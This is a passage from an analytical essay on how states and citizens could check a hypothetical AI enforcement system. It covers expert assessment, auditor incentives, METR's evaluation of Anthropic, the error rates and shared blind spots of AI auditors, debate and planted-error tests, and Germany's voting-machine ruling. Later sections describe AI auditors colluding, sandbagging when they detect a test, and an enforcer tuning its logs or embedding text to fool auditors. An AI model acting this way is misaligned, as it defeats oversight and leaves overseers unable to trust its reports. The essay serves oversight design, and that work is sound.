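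Goldman calls the overall picture "decidedly mixed" because laypeople can sometimes check an expert's track record but often cannot get it in time. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgements in disputes between experts.

### A more hopeful view

Anderson (2011), a philosopher, argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with a high-school education and web access can often judge experts well enough for democracy to work. Anderson suggests looking for expertise, honesty and responsibility. Someone whose research other specialists build on deserves more weight than someone with a doctorate in another field. Conflicts of interest and selective quotation count against a person's honesty. Responsible experts submit their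 work to other experts and answer their objections.

People can often apply the last test without understanding the subject. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no fossils of species in transition. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that this person hasn't answered the palaeontologist's evidence.

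Anderson tries the method on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and a search engine, and quickly finds a survey in which 97 per cent of climatologists who actively publish on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to global warming. Yet in 2010 only half of Americans thought most scientists believed that warming was happening. Anderson concludes that people can make these judgements but often aren't inclined to. The causes include news reports that give a few dissenters equal space, and people's habit of trusting experts who share their values. In one experiment, when a highly qualified author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values.

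National loyalty could easily have the same effect in a dispute about the enforcer. People in the laboratory's country might distrust the panel's virologist, however well qualified, while people in a rival country might distrust the director's virologist.

Two parts of Anderson's method would also be harder to use. Anderson treats refusal to share data "for no good reason" as a warning sign, but the enforcer would have a good reason to withhold a dangerous genetic sequence, and it could give the same reason when it had made a mistake. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. Thousands of climate scientists had decades to reach one, but a handful of people might have only a few weeks to assess a shutdown. The states would have to decide in advance whether a laboratory stays closed while the experts disagree.

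### Who pays the auditor?

The advice so far is for laypeople choosing among existing experts, but governments can also change the conditions under which experts work. The best evidence that these conditions matter comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

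Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the customer. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at some of the factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

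Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, so incompetence does not explain the false reports in the old one. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

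The changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A regulator also had the power to close the factories, so honest reports had consequences.

Random assignment would be easy to copy. The states could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw names for each case, so that neither the enforcer nor the director chose the auditor. They could pay the auditors from a common fund, which would also prevent each state from leaving the cost to the others. Both measures need a long enough list, because auditors drawn from only three firms would still be anxious to please everyone.

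Repeat measurements are harder where one body holds all the data. In Gujarat, the second team could climb the same chimney and take its own sample. A second team given the enforcer's log would have only the same data as the first, so it would catch a careless auditor but not a false log. To check the log itself, the states would need physical evidence from outside it, such as the contents of the freezers or readings from sensors the enforcer does not control. The states could test auditors by planting a wrongful shutdown in the log. Auditors who approved it could lose the bonus, and perhaps a place on the list.

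### Who examines AI companies now?

Outside examination of advanced AI is still a small field, and much of it depends on AI companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of government money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it access to models and free usage. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic scheme.

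Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an unusually open arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access", and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It gives them evidence that it withholds from the public because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive.

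*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. That comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there at the company's invitation.

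Access does not guarantee a good examination. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The system is half reformed by the standards of the Gujarat experiment. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but the company still chooses its evaluators, who need to stay on good terms with it if they want to continue. Even so, METR (2026) wrote in May 2026 that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report cited a staff survey that was too small and asked questions that were too crude. Three months later METR staff were working inside the company, so they evidently had not lost their access because of the criticism.

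### A judgement nobody else can retrace

METR's main task at Anthropic was to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, or about half a person-year. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

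METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Readers can examine some of the reasoning. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of model ability, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, and METR gave two possible explanations for the difference.

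Outsiders cannot see much of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment's terms let the company redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

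Goldman's five kinds of evidence give only modest help to a member of parliament deciding whether to believe the estimate. The member can follow some of METR's argument but not the part that relies on redacted material. No second team has published a competing judgement based on the same evidence, which matters because METR acknowledges that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved shared the main judgement, which leaves open what the others thought. METR's finances and its record of criticising Anthropic are reassuring about its honesty but less informative about whether it interpreted difficult evidence correctly.

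Still, the public learned things from METR that it could not have learned from Anthropic's published documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version included a central estimate just below double and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

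An insider with permission to speak can therefore tell outsiders that a published summary is rosier than the file behind it. The states could give several teams that kind of access to the enforcer and have each write down its conclusions before seeing the others'. If three teams from rival countries agreed about the sealed evidence, a delegate would be close to the situation in the first row of the table above, at least on what the evidence meant. The enforcer should have no say in which passages the teams must remove. A court could read the passages and decide.

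### Journalists with a copy of the model

People with no official role sometimes do this very well. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used an algorithm to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Accenture built the first version. The algorithm gave each person a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, family circumstances, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. Recipients could not see how it reached their scores.

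Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED reconstructed the system and published the results in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They had used freedom-of-information laws to ask public bodies around Europe about similar algorithms. Rotterdam was unusually forthcoming and eventually gave them the code and the finished model. It also accidentally gave them training data.

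With a working copy of the model, the journalists could change one fact about an imaginary person and see how the score moved. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. Specialists who examined the model's accuracy thought it did little better than random selection. The journalists explained their methods in detail and asked academics to review them, so readers did not have to take the findings on trust, as they must with much of METR's assessment.

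Rotterdam's own audit office had warned in 2021 that the algorithm could produce biased results, and the city had stopped using it by the time the journalists' story appeared. The journalists could not show from the model alone that a particular family had been wrongly investigated, but they turned a general warning into a demonstration that a newspaper reader could follow. A working copy of the enforcement AI would be much more dangerous to release than a welfare model, so the states might let journalists use one inside a secure building, where they could change the inputs but take nothing away.

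### Do intermediaries need disclosure at all?

METR and the Rotterdam journalists are both intermediaries, who examine something on behalf of people who can't examine it themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, the critics of disclosure laws, like intermediaries, but they argue in The Regulatory Review that good ones are a substitute for compulsory disclosure and do not need it to do their work.

This is often true of ordinary products. A consumer magazine can buy twenty washing machines and run them until they break, and a restaurant critic can book a table. Neither needs a document from the seller, and their advice is probably more useful than anything the seller would write. The argument works because the product is on sale and a dissatisfied customer can describe what happened.

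Some intermediaries could study the enforcer without seeing its log. Journalists could interview staff at a laboratory it had shut down, and scientists could compare its claims with their own sensor readings. They might establish that the shutdown was a mistake. But nobody can buy a second enforcer to test, and interviews would not reveal which laboratories it had looked at and left alone. To find that out, an intermediary would need records that only the enforcer would have.

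When one organisation holds the evidence, successful intermediaries have usually relied on laws requiring disclosure. American community groups challenged bank mergers using lending figures that banks had to report. Rotterdam's journalists relied on freedom-of-information laws and a lucky mistake. METR's work at Anthropic is the best counterexample, since the company gave METR access voluntarily. But Anthropic limited what METR could publish and could decline to renew the arrangement. METR notes that the earlier Anthropic report it criticised also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

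Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that a good intermediary makes it unnecessary to send every citizen a form. For the enforcer, this is an argument for disclosing to intermediaries instead, who would need far more detail than the public does and a right to obtain it that the enforcer could not withdraw. That right might work like a rule Cofone and Strandburg propose. When a system's errors fall much more heavily on some groups than on others, the law would presume that its operator must disclose more, unless the operator can justify keeping the information secret. Under such a rule, a pattern of wrongful shutdowns in the director's country would be enough to make the enforcer explain why the sealed part of the log should stay sealed, and the director would not have to prove what was in it before anyone was allowed to open it.

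## Can AI do the reading, and who checks the AI?

Once the sealed part of the log was open, somebody would have to read it. An AI auditor, meaning an AI system that examines another AI system or its records, could read in an afternoon what would take a team of people years. Tests published in 2026 show that such auditors can find faults that experts have missed. But the auditors also raise many false alarms and tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Most of the people who have to decide whether to believe them couldn't judge the evidence themselves.

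### How much do AI auditors find?

Benchmarks are the standard tests that developers use to measure AI systems, and they often contain mistakes. A typical task comes with written instructions, a reference solution and a script that marks the answer, and these can contradict one another. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models all the parts of 50 bioinformatics tasks and asked them to look for contradictions. Human experts had separately revised 17 of the tasks, correcting what Tu and colleagues counted as 24 distinct problems. The best model found 13 of these (54.2 per cent), and the five models' combined findings covered 20 (83.3 per cent). The whole audit cost less than $15 and took under twelve minutes.

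Checking the enforcer would involve similar work, since readers would look for discrepancies between its specification, code and logs. The models also found things the experts had overlooked. For example, all five identified that one reference solution dropped two samples, which the instructions didn't mention.

The figure of 83.3 per cent doesn't account for wrong or trivial reports. The five models produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched nothing on the experts' list. Tu and colleagues reviewed those 272 in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency. Those 24 pointed to five separate problems. Most of the rest were minor warnings or matters of scientific judgement. Pooling the five models' findings catches more because it keeps everything any of them reported, so it also keeps the bad reports.

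Whether an AI auditor helps a person is a separate question. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that does scientific research and keeps an organised record of every step. They generated a paper from one of its projects, planted errors that misrepresented the results, and gave eight reviewers an hour to find what was wrong. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the research records and an AI auditor that could search them and answer questions. Reviewers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the four without it found one error between them.

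The gap is large, but four people per group is very few. The second group had both the records and the AI, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A related test suggests the records mattered a great deal. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from another of the system's projects, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to pick those out. They scored it from 0 to 1, combining how many altered claims it caught with how many of the claims it flagged had been altered. It scored 0.965 when it could read the records and 0.268 when it could read only the report.

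AI auditors did worse with the records of two other research systems, where the evidence existed but was scattered. For example, only three of six auditors noticed that a figure of 44.3 per cent appeared in a report as 58.7, because the main summary only pointed to another file that held the true number. Before anyone builds the enforcer, the states could require a log format that links every claim directly to its evidence.

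Planted errors of this kind contradict something in the record, so an auditor has a fair chance of catching them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people with AI assistance were barely better than random guessing at telling tampered research records from honest ones. The best AI models probably did somewhat better.

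### The auditor's briefing

An auditor's findings also depend on what it is given to read beforehand. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, one AI invents a situation to see whether another AI will misbehave in it, and a third AI scores the result from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding assistants would cheat on an impossible task, and varied the background material they gave the auditor. The average cheating score for one pairing of auditor and assistant fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had an existing program to draw on for inspiration. For another pairing, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor had records of the assistant's behaviour on a related test.

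The assistants were the same throughout. Much of the increase also appeared when the auditor had only a short summary of the related test and none of the records. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other kinds of misbehaviour, and each average comes from about twenty runs, so the scores are only approximate. But if the enforcer's builders chose the auditor's background reading, they could make the enforcer look better without changing or hiding anything, and perhaps without meaning to. The states should choose the background reading themselves, try several versions, and publish all the scores.

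Automatic summaries of a log can mislead in a similar way. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had AI models solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. Software then labelled each record by whether the model had checked the calculator. The models often replaced a wrong number with a different one, usually the right one, without running the calculator again. The software recorded no check, even though the final answer was correct. Its "verified" label agreed poorly with human reviewers, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

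An AI reader might report that the enforcer had "verified" 99 per cent of its sensor readings. Before relying on that, the appeal body would need to know what counted as "verified" and look at some of the entries labelled that way.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one in a thousand of the enforcer's acts is a violation, and an AI auditor catches 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful acts. Out of a million acts, 1,000 are violations, and the auditor catches 800. The other 999,000 are lawful, and the auditor flags 49,950 of them. So 800 of its 50,750 alarms are correct, or about 1.6 per cent.

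If *p* is the share of acts that are violations, *s* is the share of violations the auditor catches, and *f* is the share of lawful acts it wrongly flags, then

*share of alarms that are right = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]*

With *s* at 80 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the result depends heavily on how often the enforcer misbehaves.

| Violations | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
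| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% |

The fewer violations the enforcer commits, the larger the share of alarms that are false. At one violation per thousand acts, 98 of every 100 alarms would be wrong, and a person who spent an hour on each alarm would need about 25 working years to check them all. Staff may also stop paying attention to the alarms, as Cloudflare did when it left noisy certificate alerts switched off for some of its own sites. For half the alarms to be right, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one lawful act in 1,250.

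Published error rates are much higher than that. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners to read the logs of AI systems taking benchmark tests and look for four kinds of flaw, such as an answer left where the system could find it. Judged against human reviewers, the scanners caught between 17 and 93 per cent of the flaws, depending on the kind of flaw and the model used. They wrongly flagged between 3 and 16 per cent of sound logs. The scanner that caught 93 per cent of flaws wrongly flagged 14 per cent of sound logs, so if one log in a thousand contained a violation, only about one in 150 of its alarms would be right.

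Some false alarms arose because the scanners lacked context. For instance, they flagged missing software that the test's designers had left out on purpose. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize the scanners' performance, and newer models may do better. But the human reviewers saw the scanners' verdicts before giving their own, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

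A second auditor could remove many false alarms. Suppose it had the same 80 and 5 per cent rates, re-examined all 50,750 alarms, and made its mistakes independently of the first. About 640 real violations and 2,500 false alarms would remain, so 20 per cent of the alarms would be right. A third such auditor would raise this to 80 per cent, but the three would together have missed almost half of the violations. If the auditors tended to make the same mistakes, the second and third would mostly repeat the first one's false alarms.

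### Three auditors with one blind spot

Shared mistakes also increase the share of violations that every auditor misses. Suppose the states use three auditors, each of which misses 20 per cent of violations, and count a violation as caught if any auditor flags it. If the auditors' errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If their errors are identical, all three miss the same 20 per cent, so the second and third auditors catch no additional violations.

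Real auditors would probably be somewhere in between. For example, 10 per cent of violations might be of a kind that none of the three can recognise. Their misses among the rest might be independent, with each auditor missing 20 per cent of all violations.

| How the auditors' misses are related | Violations that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% |
| A shared blind spot covering 10% of violations | 10.1% |
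| Identical | 20% |

Adding a hundred auditors with the same blind spot would reduce the middle figure only to 10 per cent. In that case, the correlation between any two auditors' errors is 0.44, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Several teams have measured how similar AI models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

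Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, using a different measure, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). When they asked nine AI judges to mark other models' answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. An auditor built much like the enforcer might therefore approve the errors it would have made itself.

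Work from 2026 estimates how much a panel of AI judges is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are equivalent to:

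*effective judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]*

Kohli measured *r* at 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would hardly ever all agree on a wrong answer. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

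Stronger models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5. Treating those ten judges' votes as independent could also make weak evidence look strong. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons, one system was significantly better under a test that did so but not under a test that allowed for shared errors.

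Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that 37 models all got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the paper attributes to a flawed test. Bad keys matter most for accurate models. If a model scores 92 per cent and 2 per cent of the key is wrong, a quarter of its apparent errors may not be errors. Many of Kohli's questions were also ones that people disagree about. The true correlations could well be lower than the published ones, but even a small correlation makes joint misses much more common. If the shared blind spot covered only 1 per cent of violations, the correlation would be about 0.04, and the three auditors would jointly miss 1.7 per cent of violations, about twice as many as if they were independent.

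Hossain and colleagues found that adding smaller models to a panel of leading ones made it more independent, because the two groups shared few errors. A panel of six leading and five smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, against 1.9 for the six leading models alone. The mixed panel's majority verdicts were still slightly less accurate than those of the three strongest models. The states might want to use the strongest models to judge which of the enforcer's alarms deserve attention, and a more varied group to look for violations the strongest ones miss.

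### A chain with no obvious end

A citizen who cannot judge the enforcer cannot judge its AI auditor either. If a second AI checked the auditor, the citizen would have to judge that AI too, and so on. Goldman's novice faces the same problem when choosing between experts, except that here each new expert is another machine the novice doesn't understand. The series of checks ends only where people can check something themselves or have good reason to trust whoever did.

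One natural way to end the chain of checks is to give a person the final say. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* with 71 people looking for failures in an AI shopping assistant. One AI suggested ways to provoke the assistant, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The human auditor decided what counted as a failure and what to submit.

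With this help, the share of attempts that the auditors judged successful rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. But in 96 per cent of the exchanges the AI flagged, the person chose the same type of failure as the AI, and people submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the AI may have been right, but some participants described it as thinking for them. If an appeal body approved an AI's draft rulings in this way, the AI would in effect be deciding the appeals, even though the body formally had the final say.

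Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI products. These practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing AIs too. They asked when the AI that suggested attacks had last been updated, why it had chosen particular ones, and whether its ideas were becoming repetitive. One described the change in the work as "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). These questions matter because if an audit finds half as many violations this year as last year, the enforcer may have improved, or an update may have made the auditor worse. The states could find out which by keeping the old auditor and running both versions on the same log.

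Adding a person doesn't always improve on the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second result comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of a task. In the laboratory case, the AI could search the log while human inspectors opened the freezers, instead of both judging the same entry.

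AI agents did most of the work for that study, so Vaccaro and colleagues had to check their own AI auditors. They reviewed 30 papers by hand at each stage and had an AI from a different model family review a larger sample. The two AIs mostly agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that either was accurate, since models from different families may make similar errors.

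### Where the chain could stop

#### Auditors from rival states

The United States and China could each build an auditor, and the public could rely on what both confirmed. This would work well against favouritism, because neither country's auditor would have a reason to overlook a backdoor planted by the other country.

It would work less well against honest mistakes. Kohli's panel included models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek alongside American ones and was still worth only about two judges. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another. So if both auditors approve a shutdown, neither government is likely to have rigged the audit, but both auditors may have misread the same genetic sequence. People might learn more when the auditors disagree, because human experts would then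 have a specific entry to examine.

The arrangement also assumes that each auditor serves the state that built it. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, rival AIs make a private deal at the expense of both governments. If real auditors did the same, their secret cooperation would look exactly like honest agreement.

#### Planted errors

The states could test an AI auditor with invented violations, as they would any other reader of the log, and people who cannot follow an audit could still understand the result. If the AI reports all 100 of 100 invented violations, it probably misses fewer than 3 per cent of such violations, because an auditor that missed 3 per cent would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The states would also have to count false alarms, since an auditor that flagged every entry would also get a perfect score.

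The result applies only to violations like the planted ones. Mohl and colleagues inserted artificial flaws while developing their scanners but measured the scanners' performance on real logs, which takes far more work. They estimated that a reasonably precise measurement needs about 100 confirmed flaws, and that if one log in ten has a flaw, people have to read about 1,000 logs to find that many. If one log in a thousand had a flaw, they would have to read about 100,000.

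Developers have also run such exams on whole models. According to a January 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's audits could catch a model trained to work openly against the company, but an enforcer with a secret purpose would be less open. The auditor may also realise it is being tested. Researchers worry that AI models behave differently when they notice a test, and a dishonest auditor could report every violation that looked planted and stay silent about the real ones. Some of the planted errors would therefore have to copy real violations that people had already confirmed.

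#### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so the honest side would tend to win. In the laboratory case, one AI could argue that the shutdown was justified and another that it was not, and the appeal judges would decide.

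Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about texts that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked the genuine quotations. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent with neither the text nor a debate. A Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton later used AI models weaker than the debaters as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. On other tasks, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

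The evidence is encouraging for cases where judges lack information, as appeal judges often would. But in Khan's experiment, every question could be answered from the text. The enforcer's log can show what the sensor reported but not whether the sensor was right. If the key evidence is a genetic sequence that the judges are not allowed to see, they cannot check quotations from it. And if both debaters overlooked the point that mattered, neither would raise it. Debate would probably be most useful for disputes about what the log contains, such as whether the enforcer ignored a reading that pointed to a vaccine.

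#### Proofs and internal activity

A machine-checked proof ends the chain more reliably, because a simple program would reject any faulty step even if a dishonest AI wrote the proof. But this works only for a claim someone can state exactly, such as the five-signature rule. Nobody can yet state formally what it means for a laboratory's staff to be making a weapon.

People could also examine the AI directly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which could expose a hidden purpose missing from the log. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained that a Google DeepMind team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to work it could test on existing ones.

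Even with good tools for doing this, citizens could not check the resulting account of the model's inner workings for themselves. The states could test the tools, as they would any other auditor, on models with a hidden purpose that the testers already know. But success would be reassuring only if any hidden purpose in the enforcer were hidden in a similar way.

### When the enforcer knows who is reading

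An auditor that does well on today's records may do worse once the enforcer starts tailoring its records to that auditor. Companies have already adapted to machine readers. Investors often use software to judge the tone of company filings, partly by counting negative words. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied what companies did after the list came out.

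Companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid the words on the new list more than those on an older, general-purpose list of negative terms. A general turn towards cheerful writing should have reduced the use of both, so the difference suggests that companies were writing for the software. They also made their filings easier for machines to process. On calls with investors, their managers spoke in ways that voice-analysis software rates favourably.

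A company can choose gentler words without hiding facts, and Cao and colleagues do not show that these companies were in worse shape than they appeared. But an investor who relied on the word count might have mistaken a change in wording for an improvement in a company's prospects.

The enforcer could adapt much faster than a company, and without being told to. If its designers penalised it for every successful appeal, and AI auditors found most of the grounds for appeal, training would reward any wording that those auditors tended to pass. With a copy of an auditor, the enforcer could try a thousand versions of a log entry and publish the one that raised the least suspicion. It might also include text that a person would ignore but that changed how the auditor interpreted the rest. Entries that were mostly raw measurements, with little prose, would make this harder.

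Outsiders want to inspect an auditor before they trust it, but publishing the auditor's code and briefing would show the enforcer how to get past it. The states could keep each auditor secret until it had finished its work, then publish it and replace it with a different one. Meanwhile, people could read a random sample of the entries the auditors had passed to see whether anything looked wrong.

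The states could also have new auditors reread old logs. The enforcer cannot secretly rewrite last year's entries in an append-only log, and it could not have tested them on an auditor that didn't exist yet. A new auditor might still miss the same things as the old one, so the states should choose one whose past errors differ from the old one's.

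## Can the checks be made simple enough for ordinary citizens?

Choosing AI auditors by comparing their past errors is a job for specialists, and everyone else would have to trust those specialists. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that voters should not have to place this kind of trust in the people who test voting machines. Some of the court's reasoning also applies to an enforcement AI. But experiments with voters show that people often skip even a simple check.

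### The German voting machines

In the 2005 parliamentary election, about two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Polling staff could see that a machine had registered a vote for each person who used it, but not whether it had registered the vote correctly.

A federal institute had tested sample machines, and the Interior Ministry had approved the design. The ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had studied a similar Dutch model and told the court that someone with brief training would need less than five minutes to swap the chip holding the software. The ministry answered that an attacker would also have to get past each town's security, and that letting everyone verify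 every technical detail was too much to ask.

The court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2009) held the machines unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It based this on three principles. In a democracy, parliament's authority begins with an election, and the state's duty to run elections properly is not enough to establish that authority. Voters must be able to check for themselves that the result is right, so that they can correct manipulation and dismiss unfounded suspicion. In a republic, elections are the shared business of all citizens, and so is checking them. The rule of law requires that people can see what state bodies do, including those that run elections.

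The court thought computers made such checks more important. Falsifying paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, but one altered program can change the votes on every machine that uses it.

Official tests could not replace the citizen's own check, and publishing the source code would not help much. Only specialists can evaluate tests and code, and both concern a stage long before anyone votes. A voter who had read a test report that found no faults would still not know whether the machine in the polling station had recorded their vote correctly.

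The court did not forbid electronic voting. It suggested a machine that prints each vote on paper, so that the voter can check the paper before casting the vote and officials can count the papers later. Voters could also mark a paper ballot that a scanner reads.

The court allowed exceptions where another constitutional interest justifies them. Postal voting, for example, limits public checks but lets more people vote. Officials may also do some preparatory work out of public view. The court rejected speed as a reason for an exception, since Germany usually had a provisional result within hours anyway. It also rejected ballot secrecy as a reason, because voters can inspect their own paper record in private. The court let the election result stand because nobody had shown that a machine had malfunctioned and the law had been unclear at the time.

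### From elections to an enforcer

The argument from the rule of law is the easiest to apply to an enforcement AI, because an enforcer that locks laboratories exercises public power and one bad update could affect every country at once. The arguments from democracy and the republic are harder to extend, because they concern how citizens hand over power, not everything officials later do with it. The judgment does not require that untrained citizens be able to check a reactor inspection. People can leave inspections to officials partly because they can vote out the government that employs them.

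Citizens could not vote out an enforcer, and the nearest equivalent would be the states' periodic decision on whether to renew its mandate, so the court's standard fits that decision best. Anyone should be able to find out how their government voted, add up the votes and see whether the enforcer stopped when the states told it to. The states could also switch the enforcer off once a year in front of observers from every country. Citizens would not need an expert to recognize a failed drill, though a successful one would not prove that the enforcer would obey in a real dispute.

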